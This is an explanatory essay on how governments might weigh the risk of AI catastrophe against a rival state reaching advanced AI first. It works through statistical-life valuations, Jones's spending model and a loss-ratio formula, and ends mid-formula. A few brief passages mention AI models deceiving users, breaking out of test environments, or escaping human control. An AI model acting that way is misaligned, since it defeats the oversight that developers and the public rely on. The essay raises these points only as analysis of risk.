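# Rival-state AI dominance as a loss to weigh against AI catastrophe in national cost-benefit analysis

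## How a government prices AI catastrophe when it counts only its own citizens

Governments planning for advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most economically and militarily relevant cognitive work, must consider two large potential losses. An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused disaster that kills or permanently disempowers most of a country's citizens, whoever built the system. Rival dominance is the outcome in which a rival state gains a lasting power advantage by reaching advanced AI first, without a catastrophe. Reducing the risk of catastrophe can increase the risk of rival dominance, because safety measures can delay a country's AI development and may let a rival overtake it. Economists have a standard way to price the danger of catastrophe but no agreed price for rival dominance, so people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about what a government should do.

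### The national count and the price of a small risk

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's gains and costs in money. A national count is a cost-benefit analysis that includes only gains and losses to a country's own citizens, so it gives no weight to a foreigner's death. This is an odd way to assess a disaster that might kill everybody, and it is inadequate as a complete ethics, but it gives a useful lower bound on a policy's value. If a measure against catastrophe is worth its cost to Americans alone, it is worth at least as much when other people are counted, provided it does not harm them.

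American agencies have not always followed the same rule on whose welfare to count. Their rules for cost-benefit analysis are set out in Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. A peer reviewer of a draft revision argued in *Advice on Guidance* that the main analysis should cover citizens and residents within US borders. The final version of November 2023 nonetheless let agencies count effects on non-citizens abroad in some cases, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains. The White House withdrew that version in January 2025 and restored the 2003 text.

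To include deaths in a cost-benefit analysis, an agency uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Researchers estimate it from what people will pay for a small cut in their own chance of dying this year, often about 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for that cut, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes how researchers can either ask people what they would pay or observe their choices, such as buying smoke alarms or taking a dangerous job for higher pay. US agencies rely mainly on wages.

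Ten million dollars is a round figure for the value of a statistical life, and it is now low. The table accompanying the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists yearly values from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025.

At $10 million per life, a 1% risk of death is valued at $100,000 per person. For some 340 million Americans, the total is about $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. With the department's newer figure, it would be about $48 trillion. Either amount is the value of removing the whole risk for certain, which no policy can do. Setting a budget therefore also requires estimates of how large the risk really is and how much of it spending can remove.

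### How much spending the sum justifies

Shulman and Thornley wrote partly against an argument from their own side. Longtermists, who give great weight to how the far future goes, have argued for preventing catastrophe because extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They claim that the deaths of people now alive are reason enough to prevent catastrophe, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more prevention than governments pay for.

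They take their risk figures mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population is under 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or roughly 1% over the decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

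Only part of this 1% comes from AI. Applying the same steps to Ord's 10% estimate for AI alone gives a risk of about 0.6% per American, and removing that risk would be worth around $20 trillion at $10 million a life. Spreading the risk evenly over decades is also a simplifying assumption. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the worst of the AI risk may be more than ten years away, and that the AI estimates are the most speculative of the set.

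Their proposed spending package consists of prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control steps, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. For a population of 330 million, that saves an expected 181,500 American lives. Nearly all their other assumptions are deliberately conservative. They value a life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, and they discount the benefit at 7% a year. It is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved go to Americans already alive, which leaves $517 billion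 if only they count. If the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the costs. Also using a central estimate for the value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate raises that ratio to more than twenty.

The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across the many possible worlds that fit the present evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This is a judgment, though a modest one. It also covers the whole package, and AI is a small part of that. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, while most of the money goes to biological defences. But at their pessimistic values, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by only about 1 in 65,000. A sceptic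 would more or less have to argue that safety work achieves nothing, or that it has some cost the calculation omits.

They also consider the policy politically realistic, because US agencies have had to run cost-benefit tests on major regulations since the Reagan years. That reason is weaker now. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the second Trump administration has in effect replaced the cost-benefit test for new rules with a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings.

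In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone and asks what share of national income should go to reducing the risk. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans facing a mortality risk of around 0.3% cut back economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount to give up.

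So he builds a model, in which one person stands for the whole population. This person has an income, spends an amount x on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, c. Some years later the catastrophe either happens or does not, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. Whoever survives goes on to enjoy a future worth V. The best amount to spend is where

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the value today of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the value of spending that dollar on protection instead, which equals the fall in risk, −δ′(x), times the value of the life ahead, discounted by β because it comes later.

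In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of catastrophe in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Under these assumptions, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or nearly $5 trillion a year at the current size of the US economy, which would still leave a risk of 0.67%.

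Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The risk comes due in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

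None of these cases falls below 5%, but each changes only one number. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with all the main numbers drawn at random, including the risk (between 0 and 2%) and the value of a life (between $5 million and $15 million). The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was 1% or more in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The zeros come from a rule that multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to remove that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, even the first dollar is wasted. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the money were five times less effective, or the risk five times smaller, the product would drop to 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The range therefore depends largely on how much spending reduces the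 risk. Jones has no measurement of that, so he lets the effectiveness vary from 0 to 99%.

Jones's practical advice is more modest than his averages. In slides from August 2025, he calls spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

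### Why VSL times a large risk is only a rough guide

The figure of $10 million comes from people who face risks of about 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and the multiplication assumes that people would pay a hundred times more to avoid it. Most could find $1,000. Few could find $100,000, which is more than GDP per person. At a 10% risk the same multiplication asks for $1 million each, or $340 trillion for the country, a sum that has no meaning as a budget. As the payment grows, every further dollar comes out of something the payer needs more, so what people would really pay falls further and further below the straight line. (If the question is how much they would demand to accept the risk, the error runs the other way.)

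Jones's figures suggest how quickly simple multiplication becomes inaccurate as the risk rises. His shortcut treats every dollar as equally painful to give up, however many have already gone, and ignores most of the diminishing returns to safety spending. At his baseline risk of 1%, the shortcut gives safety spending of 40% of GDP, while the full solution gives 15.8%. At a risk of 0.5%, it gives about 10%, against 8.3%. So the shortcut is tolerable at 0.5% but far off at 1%, and many published estimates of AI risk are higher than 1%.

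Wage studies also measure scattered, private risks, where one worker dies and the town carries on, not the risk of everyone dying together. Shulman and Thornley suggest that death in a catastrophe may deserve a higher value than death in traffic, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency has recommended a higher value for cancer. And VSL covers only death. An AI catastrophe might leave people alive but permanently powerless, and no labour market shows what they would pay to avoid that. The $34 trillion figure is best read as an order of magnitude. It is enough to show that present spending is far too low if safety spending works at all, but too crude to determine the right amount.

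### The rival missing from both sums

Shulman and Thornley's chapter does take other countries into account. Nations that race to build AI may cut corners, which raises the risk for everyone. Nations can also share the cost of reducing the risk. On the chapter's conservative figures, a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. The chapter does not count any loss to Americans from another country's success, so its calculation would include no loss if a rival state built advanced AI first and nothing went wrong.

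Jones's model includes no rival, because one person represents everybody. Safety spending does not affect how fast AI raises income in the model, so people give up only consumption for safety. But in his slides Jones suggests slowing down as one possible way to reduce the risk, and a slowdown sacrifices more than consumption if somebody else keeps going. He lists competition and race dynamics there as an open question. In the interview with Gilson he does describe a race, but between AI companies rather than states. He calls it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

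The rival objection is that if a country slows AI development for safety, another country may achieve dominance in AI first, leaving the first country's citizens worse off. On this view, a government that counts its citizens' losses must count this one too. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 gave the objection some support, since it included effects on US strategic interests among those that agencies should consider, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. The objection is stronger in a national count than in a global one, because a national count excludes any gains to the rival's citizens that might offset part of the loss.

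The objection adds another loss of unknown size to the cost-benefit analysis, but only for safety measures that give up time or resources in the race. That alone does not show that safety spending is a mistake.

The United States and China are the main case because the literature is overwhelmingly about them, and most of it is written from the American perspective. The reasoning isn't specific to the United States, though. An official in Beijing who counts only Chinese citizens can do the same calculation and will count American dominance as a loss.

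## Adding the rival to the calculation

The rival objection has four steps:

1. A rival state may reach advanced AI first.
2. If it does, the country's citizens will lose a great deal, even without a catastrophe.
3. Safety measures make this likelier, because they take time, money or computing power away from the race.
4. The government should therefore subtract the extra expected loss from the benefit of those measures.

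American officials and companies regularly assert the three premises. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", put the US lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, illustrates the damage a rival could do in its policy paper *2028* (2026) with the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. On the third premise, Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, relays a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development because the country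 would lose its competitive edge to China.

If the premises are true, there is a loss to subtract, but they don't establish its size. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for deliberately slowing frontier AI development to leave time for safety work. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Yet in a later essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He and Johnson both fear a Chinese lead but disagree about how much slowing down is worth.

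### The expected loss

A simple formula puts the two dangers on one scale. It is an illustration, not a published model, and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Let the citizens' loss be 1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 if their own country is first and nothing goes wrong. Their loss from rival dominance is d, the loss ratio, so a d of 1 means that rival dominance is as bad as catastrophe. Because losses are measured against a win, d includes whatever the citizens forgo by not winning, as well as any harm the rival does to them.

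| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the rival is first | 0.20 |
| r_o | Chance of catastrophe if the country's own developers are first | 0.10 |
| r_r | Chance of catastrophe if the rival is first | 0.15 |
| d | Loss ratio | 0.3 or 1 |
| Δr | Amount by which the safety measure cuts r_o | 0.02 |
| Δq | Amount by which the safety measure raises q | 0.03 |

The expected loss is

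(1 − q) · r_o + q · [r_r + (1 − r_r) · d]

The country is first with probability 1 − q, in which case its citizens face the risk r_o from their own developers' systems. If the rival is first, they face the risk r_r from its systems, and if no catastrophe follows, they still lose d. The rival's accidents belong in the sum because badly built advanced AI puts everyone at risk, whoever develops it, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out.

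If d is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.3), or 0.161. Catastrophe accounts for 0.110 of that and rival dominance for 0.051. If d is 1, the total is 0.280, and rival dominance accounts for more than half of it.

The formula has only two finishing orders, but real competition may not produce a clear winner. Anthropic warns in its paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. *The Tragedy of Productivity* raises the possibility that several countries reach advanced AI within a short time, or that spying and independent discovery prevent anyone from keeping it to themselves. In such cases the rival could be first and gain no lasting advantage. So d has to be the average loss across everything that might follow when the rival is first, weighted by probability. If lasting dominance would be 0.6 as bad as catastrophe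 but follows only half the time, and finishing second otherwise does no harm, d is 0.3.

### The test for a safety measure

A safety measure that costs time lowers r_o to r_o − Δr and raises q to q + Δq. Putting the new values into the formula and subtracting the result from the old expected loss gives the net benefit, which is positive if

(1 − q) · Δr > Δq · [r_r + (1 − r_r) · d − (r_o − Δr)]

The left side is the gain. It contains 1 − q because making a country's own systems safer helps only if those systems come first. The right side is the loss, which is the added chance that the rival is first, multiplied by how much worse that is than the country being first. The subtraction at the end accounts for the risk of catastrophe that the country still faces from its own systems if it wins the race.

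In the example the gain is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. If d is 0.3, the cost is 0.03 × (0.405 − 0.08), or about 0.010, and the measure passes. If d is 1, the cost is 0.03 × (1 − 0.08), or about 0.028, and the same measure fails. The two sides are equal at

d = [(1 − q) · Δr / Δq + (r_o − Δr) − r_r] / (1 − r_r)

which is about 0.55. So a government should adopt this measure if it thinks rival dominance is less than about 55% as bad as catastrophe, and refuse it otherwise.

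The break-even loss ratio is very sensitive to Δq. With everything else as before:

| Rise in the chance that the rival is first (Δq) | The measure passes if d is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | any value |
| 0.01 | 1.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |

At a Δq of 0.01, even someone who thinks rival dominance is as bad as catastrophe should support the measure. At 0.10, the measure is worthwhile only if rival dominance is a fairly mild loss. Two people who agree about China and AI risk could still reach opposite answers if one expects a short delay and the other a long one.

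A measure must also be worth what it costs. At $10 million per life, the net benefit of about 0.006 in the passing case is worth about $62,500 per American, or $21 trillion for the country. Straight multiplication overstates what people would pay to reduce risks this large. But even a tenth of that sum is several times the $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley propose, so the budget hardly matters in this example.

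That conclusion depends on a large Δr. Two percentage points is twenty times the reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley assume for their whole package. A measure that cut r_o by only 0.1 points, the reduction they assume, would produce a gain of 0.0008. It would pass at a d of 0.3 only if it raised the rival's chances by less than about a quarter of a percentage point, and at a d of 1 by less than a tenth of a point. A gain that small cannot justify much delay in a close race.

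### When the measure costs no time

If Δq is 0, the measure does not change the chance of rival dominance. The right side of the test is then 0, and the measure passes at any value of d, before counting its monetary cost. Even a government that believes Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction has no reason, on that account, to refuse the measure. The calculations of Shulman and Thornley and of Jones need only a small correction in this case. With q at 0.20, a fifth of the benefit is lost, because making American systems safer does not help if China's come first.

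Even that correction shrinks if the rival adopts the same safety methods. Each point the measure cuts from r_r adds q · (1 − d) points to the gain. In the example, cutting the rival's risk by 0.02 would add 0.0028 with d at 0.3. It would add nothing with d at 1, because citizens who consider rival dominance as bad as catastrophe gain nothing when the rival avoids catastrophe.

Some safety measures might even lower q. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that data centres secure enough to contain a hostile AI would also keep out Chinese spies. He adds that tracking tags on AI chips, which safety advocates want for monitoring a future pause, would make the chips harder to smuggle. If a measure does lower q, the prospect of rival dominance is a further reason to adopt it, and that reason gets stronger as d rises.

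### Three claims that people run together

In political argument, "we can't slow down because of China" usually combines three claims: Chinese dominance would be bad for Americans (d is above zero), it would be about as bad as an AI catastrophe (d is close to 1), and safety work makes Chinese dominance more likely (Δq is above zero). Each claim needs its own evidence, and the case against a particular measure requires the product of d and Δq to be large enough.

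Hardly anyone disputes that rival dominance would be bad, but how bad is open to challenge. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he calls the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Alexander makes a related point about electricity in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and all developed countries now have electricity. If AI turns out to be a similar technology, d is close to zero.

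Evidence of repression, such as Anthropic's account of facial recognition and biometric surveillance in Xinjiang, supports a d above zero. It does not by itself support the much stronger claim that d is 1. At that value r_r drops out of the formula, since r_r + (1 − r_r) · 1 is always 1. The citizens would then be indifferent between a Chinese system that kills most of them and one that leaves them alive in a world China dominates, so anyone who would rather live in that world has a d below 1.

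It is also easy to mistake a percentage cut in consumption for d. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis by Currie (2026), adds a rival to Jones's economic models. The loser of the race receives only part of the winner's consumption, and Currie suggests a cut of about 20 to 30%, partly because Japan had reached 77% of American income per head by 1980. In his model, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so at today's living standards a 30% cut is only about 6% as bad as death, which gives a d of about 0.06. A higher d has to come from other losses, such as the loss of freedom, physical security or self-government.

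Whether safety work helps the rival depends on the kind of work. Johnson's remark was about a moratorium, which would stop development altogether, so it has little bearing on a rule that requires testing for dangerous capabilities. Alexander estimates that the safety bills under discussion when he wrote would add only 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model, which would make Δq tiny. Even a real delay may help the rival less than its length suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the example of distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If American companies hold back new models for six months, Chinese companies also go six months without new American models to distill.

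### What a government can measure

A government can observe some of what it needs for this calculation. Researchers compare American and Chinese models on the same tests and express the gap in months. A company can count the weeks a safety measure takes. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and he has proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use powerful new models to develop their successors, as Common Dreams reports. Financial costs are also fairly easy to estimate.

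To get q or Δq from these figures, we have to guess how close the finish will be, because a delay changes who finishes first only if the country would otherwise have won by less than the delay. Suppose the final gap is equally likely to fall anywhere from the rival three months ahead to the country twelve months ahead. The rival's chance of being first is then 3 in 15, or 0.20, as in the example. If the rival loses no time, a two-week delay adds about 0.03 to that chance and a six-week delay about 0.09. If the rival slows by half as much as the country, the added chance is half as large. If we instead guessed that the country would finish at least six months ahead, a six-week delay would add nothing.

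Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, but policymakers seem not to have settled on how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. The policies she reviewed implied that a bigger lead is always better. Without a figure, a government can refuse every delay, however large its lead.

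The chances of catastrophe, r_o and r_r, are judgements too. Tests can show that a model deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment, and such results should change the estimates, but nobody has a record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The value of r_o also isn't fixed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models. This is why the cost-benefit test includes Δr. The size of Δr is also a judgement, and perhaps a harder one, since it requires estimating what safety researchers would achieve with the extra time.

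The loss ratio, d, is the hardest input to measure. It cannot be estimated from wage studies, and rival dominance has no close precedent, so published comparisons use assigned scores. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) scores the outcomes of racing and not racing, then lowers the value of racing against an opponent who does not race from 4 to 3, on the grounds that a decisive advantage is harder to achieve than supporters of racing assume. That may be a good reason to lower the score, but it does not establish whether the reduction should be one point or two. A break-even figure removes the need for an exact d. An official who cannot say whether d is 0.1 or 0.4 can still approve a measure that passes at any value below 0.55.

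The inputs also depend on one another, so an official cannot choose them separately. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to push companies into releasing models without prudent safety measures, which would raise r_o. A delay that narrows the lead could therefore undo part of its own Δr. Both d and the risks also depend on how powerful AI becomes. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and armies. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that an intelligence explosion, in which AI at each level of ability quickly produces the next, could give one country a decisive advantage but would also make loss of control more likely, because development would be faster and less cautious. An official who chooses a high d because they expect an intelligence explosion should therefore choose a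 high r_o and r_r as well.

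## What citizens would lose if a rival state dominated advanced AI

A government cannot choose a loss ratio until it decides what losing to a rival means. Politicians and AI companies use "losing" for at least four possible outcomes, which would affect ordinary Americans very differently: American companies sell less AI, China has a military advantage for a few years, China can give the United States orders indefinitely, or China rules the country.

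### Four outcomes that people call losing

Lost market share would be the mildest loss. American AI companies would earn less, and so would their workers and shareholders. Currie's method of comparing lost consumption with death gives a rough estimate of d below 0.01, even if the lost sales permanently cut every American's consumption by 5%, which is a lot for one industry.

A temporary military edge would put more at stake. For a few years the rival could break into American power grids more easily, and it might start a war it would otherwise have avoided. A war that killed 1% of Americans would cause 3.4 million deaths, about eight times the country's military deaths in the Second World War. Those deaths would add only about 0.01 to d, because d compares the loss with a catastrophe that could kill nearly everyone. It is hard to get d much above 0.05 without assuming a nuclear war.

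Under lasting coercion, the rival can threaten the country whenever it likes but does not invade. Americans might have to abandon allies, accept bad trade terms, pay tribute or stop criticising Beijing. Finland lived with a weak form of this during the Cold War. It kept its elections and private businesses, but it deferred to Moscow in foreign policy and its newspapers avoided offending the Soviet Union. Finns still became much richer in those decades, which suggests a fairly low d. But the Soviet Union had to worry about the United States, and a state with no equal could demand more.

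Conquest or permanent rule would end self-government. How bad that is depends on how the rulers treat people, so d could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.

| Outcome | What ordinary citizens lose | Rough d |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller share of AI markets | Some income and jobs | Under 0.01 |
| Temporary military edge for the rival | Some security, and lives if there is a war | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Lasting coercion from abroad | Income, allies, some freedom of speech | 0.05 to 0.3 |
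| Conquest or permanent rule | Self-government, liberty, perhaps many lives | 0.3 to 1 |

The ranges are rough judgements, but the gaps between them are large enough to make the distinctions useful. Writers on AI strategy often put very different outcomes under one label. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which considers how China might see an American victory, counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party falls or if the country merely stops being a great power. For an ordinary citizen, the country's loss of great-power status is very different from having foreigners overthrow and replace the government.

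Conquest could also count as a catastrophe, since the definition includes permanently disempowering most citizens. To avoid counting the same event twice, we can put deliberate rule by the rival's government under d, and AI systems that escape everyone's control under the rival's catastrophe risk, r_r.

### How a lead in AI could become domination

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case that losing the AI race would be a disaster. He argues that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists, could run billions of automated researchers and engineers and set many of them to work on weapons. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI would become a lead of decades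 in weapons.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He adds that robot factories would give the leading country more weapons as well as better ones.

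Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison alone does not show that anyone could defeat the United States. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. The winner could impose its will on any country. It could also stay in power indefinitely, because robot soldiers and police would not mutiny and mass surveillance would expose dissent before it spread. He thinks a lead of only a few months might be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

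Aschenbrenner allows that the Chinese Communist Party might leave other countries alone if it had this power, but he is unwilling to take the chance given its record, including the camps in Xinjiang and the suppression of Hong Kong. His argument supports only the claim that China would be able to dominate other countries. To estimate d, we also need to know how likely China would be to use that ability, and against whom.

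Anthropic also calls Chinese leadership in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome, but its *2028* paper describes a milder future. In its good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China shifts the balance of power in its favour by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new capability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, within weeks. It also expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would also bring a lead in other military technologies.

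In the bad scenario, Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services across poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there. Authoritarian governments help set the rules for AI and use it to automate repression. For Americans, the harm is mostly lost business and a more dangerous military rival, well short of conquest. The worst of the repression would fall on people in China and other autocracies, who are left out of a national count. The scenario therefore supports a d of a few hundredths. Justifying a much higher figure would require arguing that something worse would follow after 2028.

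### Where the argument could fail

Aschenbrenner's argument requires a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and they doubt that the first country to build it would gain such an advantage. They describe AI progress as numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner control over everyone at the level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it plausible that the winner would need something like level 30 while its competitors were at level 15.

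A lead that long would be hard to keep. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies reach only level two or three, while stopping the best-equipped government spies takes level five. A country that has fallen behind could therefore steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss theft from whichever country leads, so American spies could do the same if China were ahead. They also cite historical research by Ding and Dafoe, who think countries are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. Armies still need large numbers of weapons, and progress in the robotics needed to make them has been slow.

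Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that losing is much less frightening if nobody gets a decisive advantage, because the other countries can resist the winner together and may eventually catch up. They admit that none of this is conclusive. AI might help companies protect their models, and better algorithms might produce still better ones and keep the leader ahead. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view that in a fast enough intelligence explosion, a rival that stole last month's model would still be hopelessly behind.

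Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, doubts that there is a race to win. In *Who'll Win AI Race?*, an interview published by Homeland Security Newswire, he compares AI companies to carmakers that raise their top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour. A racing driver would care, but most people have no use for anything above 100. Similarly, most businesses may soon manage well with a model that is far from the best. This is a good reason to put a low value on lost market share. It applies less to the military danger, because Furman makes exceptions for cybersecurity and cutting-edge research, which are central to Aschenbrenner's argument.

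For American citizens, the most important question is whether nuclear deterrence would survive, because that largely determines whether a stronger rival could conquer them. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it would. An attacker would have to destroy essentially all of the other side's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, using a plan it had never tested under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its computers off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal.

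Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less certain but see similar obstacles. A nuclear bomb is 1940s technology that needs no computer, and seawater limits how far away even a perfect sensor can hear a submarine. They argue that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AI race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. It could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea, just as it did not threaten one when Russia invaded Ukraine. If deterrence fails, the winner could demand tribute or annex whatever it wanted.

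Goldstein and Salib suggest that a frightened country might preserve deterrence by giving more people the authority to launch, or by building a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, and that added risk belongs in d. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that merely expecting the winner of the AI race to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive states into all-out competition that endangers American security.

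One reply to Fearon is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence could do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence, but it does not make Aschenbrenner's prediction more likely than Fearon's. Rendall and colleagues go on to argue that if a superintelligence is that far beyond human understanding, we should doubt that Beijing or anybody else could control it. If nobody could, the result would be a catastrophe rather than Chinese rule.

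To see how much this dispute affects d, we can take one value from each range in the earlier table and imagine two people who disagree about the probabilities. The numbers are made up.

| What follows if the rival is first | d | Sceptic's probability | Believer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller market share | 0.01 | 50% | 10% |
| Temporary military edge | 0.03 | 35% | 10% |
| Lasting coercion | 0.2 | 12% | 40% |
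| Conquest or permanent rule | 0.6 | 3% | 40% |
| **Average d** | | **0.06** | **0.32** |

Both would accept the safety measure in the earlier example, which raises the rival's chance of being first by three percentage points, because it passes the cost-benefit test at any d below about 0.55. If the measure raised that chance by five points, the believer would refuse it, while the sceptic would accept it even at ten. They agree on how bad each outcome is and differ only on how likely a Chinese lead is to end in coercion or conquest.

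Both averages also rest on the assumption that winning would go well for Americans. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would let a dictator rule forever, but Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home too. That possibility lowers d, because it makes winning less valuable.

### Citizens' welfare and national power

People disagree about d partly because they want to count different things. One person may fear a Chinese lead because it would make Americans poorer or less safe, while another may simply want the United States to be ahead. International relations scholars call this the difference between absolute gains, which depend on how well a country does, and relative gains, which depend on how well it does compared with others.

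A simple formula can illustrate the difference. It uses a rivalry coefficient, ψ, which is the amount of security a country loses for each unit of AI capability that its rival has:

security = own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability

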